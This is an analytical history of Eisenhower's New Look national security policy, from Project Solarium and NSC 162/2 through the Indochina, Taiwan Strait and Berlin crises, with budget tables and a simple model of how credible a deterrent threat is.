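In the spring of 1953 Dulles outlined three possible policies to a few of Eisenhower's advisers, and Dulles's deputy, Walter Bedell Smith, suggested having a separate team develop each one. They put the idea to Eisenhower in the Solarium, a White House sunroom that gave the project its name. The three task forces worked at the National War College for more than five weeks and presented their cases on July 16. James Lay then circulated staff summaries of the cases in his *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (1953).

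Task Force A had to argue for continuing containment. Kennan, whom Dulles had dropped from the Foreign Service three months earlier, chaired it. His team estimated the cost at about $40 billion a year, perhaps somewhat more, and had no doubt the economy could sustain that for ten years or longer. It saw no urgent economic reason to cut taxes. In 1947 Kennan had worried about the strain of a much smaller effort, but the economy had since supported rearmament and a war. His team now thought the hard part was winning public support for the taxes.

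Task Force B had to argue for drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war, fought with the full power of the United States, if the bloc's forces crossed it. The team first looked for a shorter line that would take in only the areas the country could not do without, but found none. Leaving out any large area would have meant giving up overseas bases or letting the Soviet Union take major industries. So the team put the line along the bloc's existing borders. Its plan relied more on nuclear threats than the other teams' plans did, yet it added to the country's commitments, because it covered places in the Middle East and South Asia that the United States had never promised to defend. The team did not expect spending to fall below current levels, but it did expect to avoid the cost of more wars like Korea.

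Task Force C had to argue for "rollback", a campaign to break up the Soviet bloc through propaganda, covert action, economic pressure and some military operations. For example, it wanted Chinese Nationalist forces to seize Hainan, and it was ready to use atomic weapons in Korea if the fighting continued. The team estimated spending of about $60 billion a year in fiscal 1954 and 1955, falling below $45 billion by 1958. It argued that its plan would be the cheapest in the long run because the other two would never end the Cold War. Getting rid of the opponent was another way to close the gap between means and commitments, but the team admitted that it carried a greater risk of general war.

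The three teams disagreed about Soviet intentions and about risk, but none supported the fiscal side of Eisenhower's premise. They all held that the limit on defense was what the economy could produce, and that national bankruptcy was not the danger.

Eisenhower spoke after the presentations. Robert Cutler, his special assistant for national security, took notes, which the National Security Council (1953) filed with its minutes. They record no objection to the teams' arithmetic. Eisenhower argued that a government that asks a free people for "more than they want to give" over a long period can get it only by imposing more and more controls, until the country becomes a "garrison state". On this view, the economy could produce the weapons, but the government might have to take away the freedom it was defending to get them. Eisenhower allowed that a vigorous public education campaign might win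 higher taxes, but he doubted that one could keep working for decades.

He then asked the teams to combine the best features of their plans. They refused, saying their differences were too deep for anything but a watered-down compromise. When Cutler reported this, Eisenhower "seemed very put out".

The council gave the job to its Planning Board, a group of senior officials from the main departments. *Eisenhower for Our Time* lists the guidelines the board received, which drew on all three teams. They called for strong regional alliances, a capacity for nuclear retaliation and some "selective aggressive actions" against Soviet control. The council kept Task Force B's threat of nuclear retaliation but dropped its automatic rule. Robert Bowie, who sat on the Planning Board, later said that the idea of drawing a line had no significant place in the final policy. Little of rollback survived. NSC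 162/2 rules out detaching any major Eastern European country from the bloc without Soviet consent or a war.

### The council argues over budgets and troops

Eisenhower had meanwhile asked the incoming Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, for their own fresh look. They wrote their report in three days in August aboard the Navy yacht *Sequoia*. They thought American forces were spread too thin, and they proposed that defending the United States itself and being able to strike back at the Soviet Union should have priority for resources. Troops overseas would lose that priority, and many would come home. Most of the chiefs said they would give the same advice even if money were unlimited, but their chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, expected substantial savings. Humphrey called the report the most important event since the inauguration. Eisenhower was also enthusiastic, and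 said that stationing American troops abroad had always been a temporary measure to defend allies until they could build up their own armies.

On October 7 the council took up the Planning Board's draft, which set out rival positions in parallel columns. The Treasury and the Budget Bureau wanted the paper to name two threats, Soviet power and the damage that the cost of resisting it could do to the American economy. The other column treated only Soviet power as the threat and a sound economy as necessary to meet it. Eisenhower asked whether supporters of this second position would accept general mobilization and economic controls if security required them. Cutler thought their position implied that they would. Eisenhower remarked that the United States could "lick the whole world" if it adopted Hitler's system.

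Dulles objected that nobody had shown the council what an adequate defense would cost, so a decision to balance the budget would be "reached in the dark". He also asked why the talk of drastic cuts was always about defense, when the government was spending $2 billion a year to support farm prices. Joseph Dodge, the budget director, replied that the budget could not balance without cuts in security spending, and Humphrey wanted the military to be "so damned dollar conscious that it hurts". Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, pointed out that American living standards had never been higher and thought it foolish to insist that the country could spend no more.

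Dulles and Wilson had the stronger argument about what the economy could bear, since nobody on the other side offered evidence that it was near a limit. Eisenhower again raised the problem of time, saying that Americans would voluntarily make such sacrifices for two or three years but that no eloquence could persuade them to do so indefinitely. He was well placed to make this judgment about voters, though he could not prove it.

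The council settled the dispute by putting both aims in the paper. NSC 162/2 commits the government to meeting the necessary costs of security and also to "a determined effort" to balance the budget. It gives no total and leaves the cost for further study, as NSC-68 had done. The annual budget process therefore decided how much security the country would buy, and there the president and his Budget Bureau had the advantage.

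The Joint Chiefs supported a proposal in the draft to bring most American ground forces home over the next few years. Dulles thought this militarily sound, but he warned that a careless withdrawal could cause "the complete collapse of our coalition in Europe". Eisenhower said that if the communists gained control of Europe, the United States would have to spend many billions more than it already was, and that pulling divisions out abruptly would destroy European morale. The members broadly agreed with the plan to withdraw but left it out of the paper because they feared a leak.

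By October 29 the plan faced resistance from people who had drawn it up. Minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for that day show Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the Navy, objecting to a sentence that emphasized retaliatory striking power. He said it was too early to change the forces because American commitments had not changed. Humphrey asked somewhat heatedly when the time would come. "When you change our commitments," Carney replied. Wilson added that this was also why the chiefs' military answers on October 2 had been much the same as before.

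Dulles lost patience with the talk of commitments. He said the United States had promised to go to war if anyone attacked a NATO country, but had never promised to keep a particular number of soldiers in Europe. If the Soviets attacked Norway, he said, the United States would not have to fight there and would more likely strike back somewhere else, where it had the advantage.

Carney and Dulles meant different things by "commitment." Carney included both the promise and the local forces that would carry it out, so to him cutting the forces meant cutting the commitment. Dulles meant only the promise, which left the government free to change how it would carry it out. Most of the New Look depends on Dulles's definition, but Carney had a point, because Europeans judged the promise partly by the troops they could see.

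Eisenhower kept the emphasis on retaliation and refused to let the minutes record a dissent by the Joint Chiefs. He and Dulles both thought the change would take time, and Dulles estimated two or three years. Eisenhower approved the paper the next day.

### The method in NSC 162/2

NSC 162/2 called for enough strength, "at the lowest feasible cost", to deter Soviet military aggression against the United States and other vital areas, and to counter it if deterrence failed. It relied mainly on the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage" with nuclear weapons.

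Nuclear weapons were cheaper than soldiers partly because one force could protect many places at once. A division that moves from Germany to Korea no longer protects Germany. A bomber force aimed at the Soviet Union can threaten punishment for an attack on Germany, Korea or anywhere else, without moving. The government in the earlier example has ten commitments and 20 units of means, and would need 80 units to match its opponent everywhere. If it spends 10 units on a force that can devastate the opponent's homeland, it can cover all ten commitments with the same threat and have 10 units left. The threat seems to cover an eleventh commitment with no additional means, but it protects any of these places only as long as the opponent believes it.

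NSC 162/2 states that allies must supply most of the ground forces for resisting local attacks. An earlier draft added that the United States could not supply these forces itself, but the council struck out those words on October 29. Eisenhower badly wanted twelve German divisions for the defense of Western Europe, and General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, called them indispensable. Humphrey doubted that the allies could pay. He said France and others were already going broke on their current defense spending, and the United States would end up with the bill if they overspent. The council still asked Western Europe to build the largest defensive forces it could, while planning to reduce American military aid. Even with the planned German divisions, the council did not expect those forces to stop a full-scale Soviet attack from taking a large part of Western Europe, so American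 nuclear weapons had to make up the difference.

Covert action was cheaper still. NSC 162/2 authorizes covert measures to weaken communist parties, to keep anyone under Soviet control from taking power in a non-communist country, and to create "troublesome problems" inside the Soviet bloc. The CIA had already helped overthrow the government of Iran in August 1953, and it did the same in Guatemala in June 1954, both times without needing an American division.

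Under the paper's best-known sentence, the United States would, in the event of hostilities, consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". This was broader than what Eisenhower had told the council three weeks earlier, which was that the Joint Chiefs should count on nuclear weapons in a general war but should not plan to use them in "minor affairs". He thought that in some places their use would look like the start of a world war. He also wanted to consult the allies before announcing anything, because many of the bombers would fly from bases on their territory. The paper kept the policy secret for the time being. The broad reading later gained support. Wellerstein (2020), in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, quotes the equivalent paragraph from a later version of the policy, under which the United States would use nuclear weapons in general war and also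 in smaller operations "as authorized by the President".

### Dulles explains the policy in public

Officials began to describe the policy openly within weeks. In December 1953 Radford told the National Press Club that trying to keep combat-ready troops everywhere the Soviets might attack could ensure "economic collapse". He also said that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American forces.

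Dulles gave the fullest account in January 1954, in a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations, a private foreign-policy association in New York. He said the administration wanted "maximum deterrent at bearable cost", and that "massive retaliatory power" had to reinforce local defense. He argued that the free world would get more security for less money if it could respond "at places and with means of its own choosing". His argument is very close to Gaddis's definition of asymmetric containment, and he had said much the same to the council about Norway.

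Newspapers shortened this to "massive retaliation", and many readers took it to mean that any communist attack, however small, would lead to nuclear strikes on Moscow or Beijing. In the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Dulles denied that the policy meant "turning every local war into a world war", or that an attack in Asia would necessarily bring nuclear strikes on China or Russia. He argued that the free world needed the means to punish aggression severely enough to deter it, and the will to use them.

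The clarification described the speech fairly, since Dulles had spoken of reinforcing local defense, not replacing it. It was also closer to what Eisenhower had told the Joint Chiefs. But it made the threat vaguer. An opponent who knows that the United States will not necessarily use nuclear weapons over a small attack has to guess how large an attack would provoke their use, and may guess that his own would not. The council had warned in NSC 162/2 that the nuclear threat would become less effective against local aggression as Soviet nuclear stocks grew.

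### Money, soldiers and warheads, 1953 to 1960

The warhead numbers below are estimates from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and may be somewhat high. For 1962 the table lists 27,297 warheads, about 7 percent more than the 25,540 in the government's fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The outlays are for fiscal years, which then ended on June 30, and the troop numbers are for that date.

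| Year | Defense outlays | Share of national output | Army | Air Force | Warheads (NRDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | $53 billion | 14% | 1.53 million | 0.98 million | 1,436 |
| 1954 | $49 billion | 13% | 1.40 million | 0.95 million | 2,063 |
| 1955 | $43 billion | 11% | 1.11 million | 0.96 million | 3,057 |
| 1956 | $43 billion | 10% | 1.03 million | 0.91 million | 4,618 |
| 1957 | $45 billion | 10% | 1.00 million | 0.92 million | 6,444 |
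| 1958 | $47 billion | 10% | 0.90 million | 0.87 million | 9,822 |
| 1959 | $49 billion | 10% | 0.86 million | 0.84 million | 15,468 |
| 1960 | $48 billion | 9% | 0.87 million | 0.81 million | 20,434 |

The Army cut more than two-fifths of its soldiers in seven years, while the Air Force, which flew most of the nuclear bombers, cut about a sixth of its people. The number of warheads grew fourteenfold. Most of the new ones were non-strategic, meant for uses such as battlefields, air defense and war at sea rather than massive retaliation. By NRDC's count, the United States had 436 non-strategic warheads in 1953 and 13,433 in 1960, about two-thirds of the total. The armed forces were also replacing soldiers with nuclear weapons in the kinds of fighting soldiers had always done.

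The New Look saved less money than the cut in soldiers would suggest, because bombers, missiles, warheads and air defenses were expensive too. Spending fell by about $10 billion in two years, and some of that would have happened under any policy because the Korean War ended in July 1953. Spending then rose slowly, and by 1960 it was only about 9 percent below the 1953 level. Even at its lowest, it was above the roughly $40 billion a year that Kennan's team had expected ordinary containment to cost, though the two figures may not cover the same programs.

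Defense took a much smaller share of national output in 1960 than in 1953, mainly because output grew from about $370 billion to about $520 billion, partly through inflation. If output had stayed at its 1953 level, the 1960 defense budget would still have taken about 13 percent of it. NSC-68 was right that growth could make a large defense budget easier to carry, but Eisenhower kept most of the growth out of the defense budget. Holding defense at 14 percent of output would have cost more than $70 billion in 1960.

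His fear of deficits proved less well founded. A recession pushed the deficit above $12 billion in fiscal 1959, well over the $9.4 billion that had alarmed the council in 1953, but the budget was back in balance a year later. A single year can't show what twenty years of such deficits would have done, but it suggests that the economy could bear larger deficits than Humphrey thought.

### Whether the commitments shrank

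The New Look reduced means, but NSC 162/2 shows little sign that Eisenhower also reduced commitments to close the gap. Paragraph 13 lists the places where an attack would bring the United States into war with the Soviet Union, or at least with China: the NATO countries, West Germany, Berlin, Japan, the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand, the Latin American republics and South Korea. An attack on Indochina or Taiwan would "probably" compel a military response. The National Security Council added that the United States should uphold collective security through the United Nations "even in areas not of vital strategic importance". The council's list covers a large part of the world outside the Soviet bloc, compared with the three industrial centers Kennan listed for protection in 1947.

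The council came closest to admitting the problem in paragraph 38, which describes the armed forces as over-extended in support of American commitments. The paragraph then rules out any major withdrawal from Europe or the Far East "under present conditions", because allies would read it as a loss of interest in defending them. The council did not propose to drop any of the commitments. It hoped to persuade the allies that a promise to strike back directly at an aggressor, along with their own armies, would protect them better than American garrisons.

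Officials had considered doing less. Lay's summary of the Solarium discussion includes a reply to the idea of concentrating on the West and abandoning the Middle East and the Far East. The reply was that the United States might manage without those regions, but its allies needed their raw materials and trade. If Japan's industry went to the Soviet side, the United States would have to spend much more on defense. As in NSC-68, the argument from resources was strong for some places, here Japan and the oil of the Middle East, and weak for others, such as Indochina and South Korea. Where it was weak, officials again relied on the belief that one loss would lead to others. In October Eisenhower and Dulles told the council that if India collapsed, all of Asia would follow.

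The list then grew. Truman had signed defense treaties with Japan, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand in 1951. Eisenhower added South Korea in October 1953, and Thailand and Pakistan in September 1954 through the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO). A treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan followed in December 1954, and West Germany joined NATO in 1955. In 1957 Congress approved the Eisenhower Doctrine, which offered armed help to Middle Eastern countries facing attack by a communist-controlled state. Four years earlier, in NSC 162/2, the council had planned on little more than political action and limited aid for most of that region.

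This growth in commitments is consistent with relying on nuclear threats. When each guarantee needs its own divisions, an army chief has reason to object to a new one. If the same bombers back every guarantee, a new one seems to require few additional forces, and a treaty may even seem to strengthen deterrence by making the warning clearer. Eisenhower added to the country's promises and mostly changed how it would keep them. Most of the American divisions in Korea went home within a few years of the armistice, but the treaty remained, as did the five divisions in Germany that the Joint Chiefs had hoped to reduce.

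Eisenhower did hold back in some cases. In July 1953 he accepted an armistice that left Korea divided, although Task Force C wanted to press on for more. In 1956 he did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The United States had never promised to defend Hungary, so he was refusing a new commitment, and his refusal ended whatever remained of rollback.

Indochina is the best evidence that Eisenhower could give up a commitment. The council had judged it so strategically important that an attack there would probably force the United States to fight. In the spring of 1954 communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in northwestern Vietnam, and Radford favored an American air strike to save it. Eisenhower would not act without the support of Congress and allies, above all Britain, and the British refused. The garrison surrendered in May, and in July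 an international agreement left the northern half of Vietnam to the communists. Two months later SEATO's members extended the treaty's protection to the southern half.

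## When the nuclear threat became harder to believe

No American divisions backed the promise to southern Vietnam, so it depended heavily on credibility, meaning how likely an opponent thinks a government is to carry out its threat. A nuclear threat can work with very little credibility, which was much of its appeal in 1953. Over the next few years the Soviet Union built enough bombs to put even that small amount of credibility in doubt.

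### How much credibility a threat needs

Suppose an attacker gains G if nobody opposes it and loses L if the defender carries out its threat, which the attacker believes will happen with probability p. On average, attacking gains it (1 − p)G − pL. The threat deters the attacker if this amount is negative, that is, if p is greater than G/(G + L).

If a place is worth 10 to the attacker, who would lose 1,000 in nuclear retaliation, p only has to exceed 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. If the defender threatens only to fight for the place with local troops, and the attacker would lose 15 in that fight, p has to exceed 10/25, or 40 percent.

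The formula assumes that the attacker loses nothing by staying put. If the attacker expects to lose S by doing nothing, p has to exceed (G + S)/(G + L). With S at 10, p has to exceed 2 percent for the nuclear threat and 80 percent for the local defense. The National Security Council allowed for this in NSC 162/2, warning that fear of general war would not stop Soviet leaders from countering Western actions they saw as a serious threat to their security.

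The value of p depends on how much damage the opponent would do in return if the defender retaliated. Call that damage R, and let V be what the place is worth to the defender, including the effect of its loss on other commitments. A defender that weighs the two retaliates only if V is greater than R. The attacker has to guess V. Suppose it thinks that V for a small place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, so that p is 1 − R/50. For a large place such as West Germany, suppose V could be anything up to 2,000 and the attacker would gain 200, so that p has to exceed 200/1,200, or 17 percent, to deter an attack.

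| Defender's own loss (R) | p for the small place (needs 1%) | p for the large place (needs 17%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | over 99% |
| 40 | 20% | 98% |
| 50 | 0% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 50% |
| 1,800 | 0% | 10% |

As the Soviet arsenal grows, the nuclear threat stops protecting the small place long before it stops protecting the large one. Local defense depends less on the size of that arsenal. If fighting for the small place with troops means a loss of 12 for the defender, p is 76 percent, and a bigger Soviet arsenal does not change that as long as the war stays local.

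In the model, governments act on calculation. A real government might retaliate out of anger or confusion, or because a small clash had got out of control. If the chance of that alone is 2 percent, the threat still protects the small place however large R becomes. Much of the debate over massive retaliation was about whether this chance was real and whether it was wise to rely on it.

### The policy reviews of 1954

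The National Security Council reasoned similarly in paragraph 6 of NSC 162/2, warning that the nuclear threat would weaken. It expected a stalemate once both sides had plenty of bombs and aircraft, because neither would want to start a general war. To counter this, it proposed making clear to Moscow which actions would almost certainly lead to war. Such a warning raises p for the places it names but can lower p everywhere else.

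The Soviet nuclear stockpile then grew faster than American intelligence had expected. In 1953, analysts estimated it at 6 megatons (one megaton has the force of a million tons of TNT) and forecast 25 megatons for 1957. In August 1954, when the National Security Council (1954) adopted new guidelines as NSC 5422/2, the estimate for 1954 was already 25 megatons. The forecast for 1959 was 172 megatons using tested designs, and between 860 and 4,300 megatons if the Soviets mastered weapons that then seemed possible.

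The council concluded that the power to wage general war would keep deterring open attacks as long as communist leaders believed such attacks might eventually lead to general war. But it also wanted the United States to be able to defeat a local attack without starting a general war, by supporting local armies and, if necessary, sending mobile American forces. It thought the most immediate danger was subversion and civil war, which were hard to counter with any military force.

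In December the council's Planning Board went further in NSC 5440, a draft of the next year's policy (National Security Council, 1954). The board wrote that Americans and their allies should never have to choose between doing nothing about a local attack and risking nuclear devastation, but that if the choice did arise, the country must be prepared to take the risk. The board also asked for ready forces in addition to those assigned to NATO. But the budget called for smaller forces, and the Army shrank by about 290,000 soldiers in the year to June 1955.

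### Indochina, 1954

The nuclear threat over Indochina was aimed at China. In September 1953 Dulles warned that if China sent in its army, there would be "grave consequences which might not be confined to Indochina". *Targeting China* (Jones, 2008) shows that the National Security Council backed this warning in January 1954 with a plan to attack military targets in China that directly supported the war.

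China sent supplies and about 2,000 advisers, as CIA director Allen Dulles estimated, but it did not send its army. The Viet Minh, the communist-led Vietnamese forces, did the fighting. At the April 6 meeting of the National Security Council (1954), Vice President Richard Nixon pointed out that the war had grown out of civil conflict, whereas in Korea the attackers had crossed a border. So the threat may have kept the Chinese army out, if China ever meant to send it, but it did not help the French against the Viet Minh.

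American officials considered a wider use of nuclear weapons. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Viet Minh Attack Dien Bien Phu* dates an Army study of using them at the besieged garrison to March 25. But Eisenhower told the council on April 6 that there was "no possibility whatever" of intervening alone. Congressional leaders had set three conditions for intervention: a coalition that included the British Commonwealth, faster French moves toward independence for Indochina, and a French promise to keep fighting.

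On April 29, according to minutes of the National Security Council (1954), Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid agency, urged the president to hold the south even without Britain and France. Eisenhower answered that going in alone would mean general war with China and perhaps with the Soviet Union. Before committing six, eight or ten divisions, he said, he would ask congressional leaders whether it would be better to decide on general war. He was "frightened to death" of having American divisions scattered around the world, and thought the country could not survive if it "frittered away our resources in local engagements". Walter Bedell Smith looked for a middle course, such as air strikes and a training mission alongside Asian allies, but Eisenhower never found the partners he wanted. Gaddis warned that asymmetric containment may force a government to choose between escalating and doing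 nothing. This discussion fits that warning closely, and Eisenhower chose to do nothing, which was probably better than escalating.

The Soviet atomic threat affected the outcome through Britain. Radford told the council that Prime Minister Winston Churchill had cited the threat to his country as a reason for the utmost caution in the Far East. Soviet bombers could devastate Britain years before they could devastate the United States, so R rose first for the allies. The Americans needed those allies' bases and consent.

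Jones describes the same fear at a conference in Bermuda in December 1953. When Eisenhower said he would use nuclear weapons if the communists broke the Korean truce, Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, warned Churchill that Soviet retaliation would probably fall on the American air bases in eastern England. The council then narrowed its plans for Korea to military targets that directly supported an attack. In the model, a narrower strike lowers L but can raise p. If L falls from 1,000 to 100, p must be 9 percent instead of 1 percent for the threat to work, but that may be easier to reach if allies no longer object. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, refused to rewrite his plan for destroying China's capacity to make war, though he said his crews could carry it out in parts.

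Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower ever meant to fight. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Debate over Intervention at Dien Bien Phu*, some think the talk of intervention was a maneuver to make China back away and gain leverage in peace talks at Geneva, while others think he was fully prepared to act. The minutes suggest a position in between. He insisted on allies joining, which was unlikely, but he said he would take a plan for air strikes to Congress if he could be sure the French would stay and fight.

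He also gave different accounts of what was at stake. On April 6 he told the council he disliked the notion that losing Indochina would necessarily mean losing the rest of Southeast Asia. At a press conference the next day, quoted in *Indochina and the Domino Theory*, he set out the "domino theory", in which one country's fall would bring down its neighbors. A president who wants an opponent to believe a threat has good reason to exaggerate the value of the place he is defending, but the exaggeration makes losing it more damaging.

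### The Taiwan Strait, 1954 to 1958

When the Chinese Nationalists fled to Taiwan in 1949, they kept garrisons on several small islands within a few miles of the mainland. In the late summer of 1954 the communists began shelling the islands, above all Quemoy. Downing (2026), in *Risk Decision Making and Intertemporal Choice*, uses declassified records to reconstruct this crisis and the one in 1958. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs judged that the islands were not essential to defending Taiwan and could not hold out without substantial American help. A majority still wanted to fight for them, and Radford wanted to strike air bases on the mainland. Officials feared that losing the islands would wreck Nationalist morale and perhaps bring down the government on Taiwan.

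Eisenhower thought China was testing him. Through a treaty and a resolution of Congress, he committed the United States to defending Taiwan itself, but he left it uncertain whether the United States would defend the islands. He also persuaded Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, to evacuate the most exposed group, the Tachens. In March 1955 he publicly threatened nuclear strikes on China. In April Chinese diplomats signaled that China would reduce its attacks, and the crisis was over by May.

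Kulacki (2020), in *The Taiwan Strait Crisis 1954-58*, writes that Eisenhower wanted the threat to deter an attack on Taiwan and stop the shelling, and that "It didn't work". Downing counts the whole American approach, including the diplomacy, as a success because China eased off and the United States avoided war. The timing partly supports Downing, but the diplomacy and the nuclear threat came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. China never attacked Taiwan, though research in Chinese and Soviet archives suggests that it was not preparing to. It did gain the Tachens, so the nuclear threat had not protected every small island.

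Shelling resumed on August 23, 1958, this time with a blockade of Quemoy. The Joint Chiefs thought the United States would need nuclear weapons to break the blockade or defeat an invasion. Downing blames the New Look, which had reduced conventional forces and left planners dependent on nuclear ones. China had no nuclear weapons then, but its Soviet ally could retaliate for it (Military Strategy Magazine). A month earlier, intelligence officers had warned of a "grave risk that the Communists would retaliate in kind" if the United States used nuclear weapons in East Asia, and Allen Dulles had commented that fear of general war would not stop the retaliation (National Security Council, 1958).

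Eisenhower reserved the decision on nuclear weapons for himself and told the chiefs to prepare conventional measures. The Navy sent a third aircraft carrier and escorted supply ships through international waters, and the convoys got through after several attempts. The Nationalists also received modern fighters. By the end of October, China was shelling the islands only on odd-numbered days, a practice it continued for twenty years.

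Defense One (2025) credits a warning John Foster Dulles issued in September from Newport, Rhode Island, that the United States might fight for the islands. On this account, Beijing knew there were nuclear munitions on Taiwan and took the warning seriously. Dulles told the British prime minister that American firmness "will in fact deter reckless Communist action", but his hope is not evidence of why China's leader, Mao Zedong, stopped. The convoys had a more visible effect, since they defeated the blockade directly. Perhaps the nuclear threat discouraged Mao from attacking the American escorts, in which case the cheap threat worked with the help of the expensive convoys.

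The Hudson Institute argues that Mao picked the islands because the treaty did not cover them, and that there would have been no crisis in 1958 if it had. Attackers do tend to probe where p is lowest, but a firm guarantee would have given Chiang more power over American policy. He had already moved extra troops to Quemoy against American advice, which made losing the island more damaging, and Downing reports that Chiang's officials exaggerated their difficulties to draw the United States in. The historian Brands adds in *Gambling with the Fate of the World* that most of the world would have thought the Americans "out of their minds" to start a nuclear war over islands they themselves considered inconsequential. Carrying out a nuclear threat can therefore harm the country that made it, even when its opponent has no nuclear weapons.

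### Berlin from 1958

In May 1958 Robert Cutler wrote in *Draft Briefing Note for 364th NSC Meeting by Cutler*, a briefing on limited war for the National Security Council, that both sides were beginning to doubt that the United States would answer limited attacks with massive retaliation. The Soviet Union might therefore, he wrote, take steps that seemed to risk general war, "even in a place like Berlin", trusting the Americans or their allies to keep the confrontation from getting out of hand.

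Six months later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the United States, Britain and France six months to give up their rights in West Berlin. If they refused, he would hand control of the routes into the city to East Germany, which surrounded it. The Western garrison was far too small to hold the city. But unlike the Chinese islands, Berlin was on NSC 162/2's list of places where an attack would bring the United States into war, and abandoning it would have shaken West Germany's trust in every other American promise. In the model, Berlin has a very high V despite its small size.

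Eisenhower refused to prepare for a conventional war over Berlin. He told reporters in March 1959 that the United States would not fight a ground war in Europe, and the Army kept shrinking. He also agreed to talks. Khrushchev let his deadline pass while foreign ministers met in Geneva, then dropped it during a visit to the United States in September. The Western powers stayed in Berlin and kept their access to it.

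This is the best case for the nuclear threat, because the opponent was a nuclear power and local defense was nearly hopeless. But Khrushchev may have wanted negotiations more than the city, and he got them. The threat also did not settle the matter. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Massive retaliation questioned* recounts that Khrushchev revived the ultimatum in 1961 and that Kennedy responded with a large conventional build-up. That August, East Germany walled off West Berlin to keep its own people from leaving. The wall did not affect the Western garrison or its access to the city, which the United States had threatened to fight for.

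### The critics

Paul Nitze was in the audience for Dulles's "massive retaliation" speech in January 1954 and circulated a rebuttal. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, his main argument was that the United States had nearly all the world's deliverable atomic bombs in 1950, and Stalin had approved the attack on South Korea anyway. The example is weaker than it looks because the United States had not clearly promised to defend South Korea, so Stalin had no threat to disbelieve. Nitze also compared Dulles to a town that cannot afford enough police and settles for "the capability of burning the entire town down".

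Nitze thought nuclear weapons were still useful. In a 1956 article he compared them to chess queens, which might never take a piece but could still determine which side could safely advance a bishop (a limited war) or a pawn (a smaller Cold War move). He therefore thought the United States needed both nuclear superiority and larger conventional forces, and that it could still pay for both. He was hoping for a post in a Democratic administration and supplied arguments to Adlai Stevenson, the party's presidential candidate. That helps to explain his tone, though he had held much the same position while in office.

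William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, made the most careful version of the credibility argument later in 1954. He reasoned that opponents would judge an American threat by what the United States would lose by carrying it out and by how the country had behaved before. The United States had kept the Korean War limited and had stayed out of Indochina, so few would believe that it would start a nuclear war over the next small attack. Kaufmann wanted threats in proportion to the offense, which in the model's terms meant accepting a smaller L in return for a higher p.

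Henry Kissinger, then a young scholar at Harvard, argued in an essay that circulates online as *Force and diplomacy in nuclear age* (2022) that Soviet leaders with a flexible range of weapons could, through small moves, create situations from which the United States could escape only by starting a thermonuclear war. His 1957 bestseller, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, proposed preparing for limited wars with smaller nuclear weapons. Nitze reviewed the book and found fault with its calculations about explosive yields. More fundamentally, Dulles did not think the United States could use even tactical nuclear weapons in Europe without bringing on general war, according to State Department records of a 1958 conversation.

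The military was divided too. *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* (Twining, 1958) gave the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, two opposing views from the Joint Chiefs. General Maxwell Taylor of the Army and the heads of the Navy and Marines held that massive retaliation could no longer guarantee the security of the free world. They wanted forces that could fight limited wars with or without nuclear weapons. General Nathan Twining, an Air Force officer who had succeeded Radford as chairman, recommended keeping the existing policy. Both camps had money at stake, since limited war would need soldiers and ships while massive retaliation needed bombers. Eisenhower asked for more study in July, then left the wording as it was. Taylor retired in 1959 and made the argument publicly in a book, *The Uncertain Trumpet*.

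The Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts that included Nitze, raised a different problem in November 1957. It calculated that a surprise attack could destroy 90 percent of American bombers on the ground. The Soviets might then doubt that the United States could retaliate, whatever they thought of its will to do so. If only a tenth of the force survives and L falls in proportion from 1,000 to 100, the probability of retaliation needed to deter an attack rises from 1 percent to 9 percent. An attacker hoping to disarm the United States would also stand to gain far more than 10. The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a similar case in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, calling the nuclear balance "precarious".

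Eisenhower showed little enthusiasm for the Gaither report, but his administration dispersed the bombers, deployed the first Atlas missiles and sent the first Polaris missile submarine to sea. Nitze later conceded that these programs had fixed the weakness he had worried about. The Soviet missile lead he had warned of in 1958 never appeared. The weakness was much easier to fix than the problem Kaufmann described, because submarines can protect missiles from attack but do not give a government a better reason to carry out a nuclear threat over Quemoy.

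### Seven years without a major war

Eisenhower's defenders can point out that after the Korean armistice of July 1953, the United States fought no major war for the rest of his presidency, and that defense spending stayed below its 1953 level. The critics' alternative would have cost more every year.

A bolder defense is that Eisenhower left out the middle options deliberately. According to LibraryThing's summary of *Destroying the Village*, Campbell Craig argues that Eisenhower insisted on a choice between no war and total war because he thought a limited war was the most likely way for a nuclear war to begin. Readings' summary of the book describes him as having "conspired" to make war with the Soviet Union impossible, against advisers who pressed for it. In this interpretation, Eisenhower also used the threat to restrain his own government, since nobody could talk him into a small war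 with the Soviet Union if he had no plan for one.

The records support Craig fairly well on direct conflict with the Soviet Union. In July 1958 McElroy told the council that fighting between American and Soviet forces could not stay limited, and Eisenhower kept that policy over the objections of three service chiefs. The records support Craig less well on other points. When someone at the same meeting asked about a clash between American troops in Lebanon and Soviet troops in Syria, McElroy said the government would have to deal with that if it happened. Eisenhower had just sent those troops to Lebanon, and a few weeks later he approved the convoys to Quemoy. He seems to have ruled out limited war with the Soviet Union but remained willing to use limited force against other opponents.

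The absence of war is weaker evidence for deterrence than it first appears. Suppose that without any nuclear threat there had been a 5 percent chance each year of the Soviet Union starting a major war. The chance of seven years without one would then have been about 70 percent, so seven peaceful years would be little evidence that the threat mattered. If the yearly chance had been 30 percent, the chance of seven peaceful years would have been only about 8 percent, and the threat, or something else, was probably holding Soviet leaders back. People who thought those leaders were determined to expand could therefore see the peace as evidence of deterrence, while those who thought them cautious, as Bohlen did, had little reason to.

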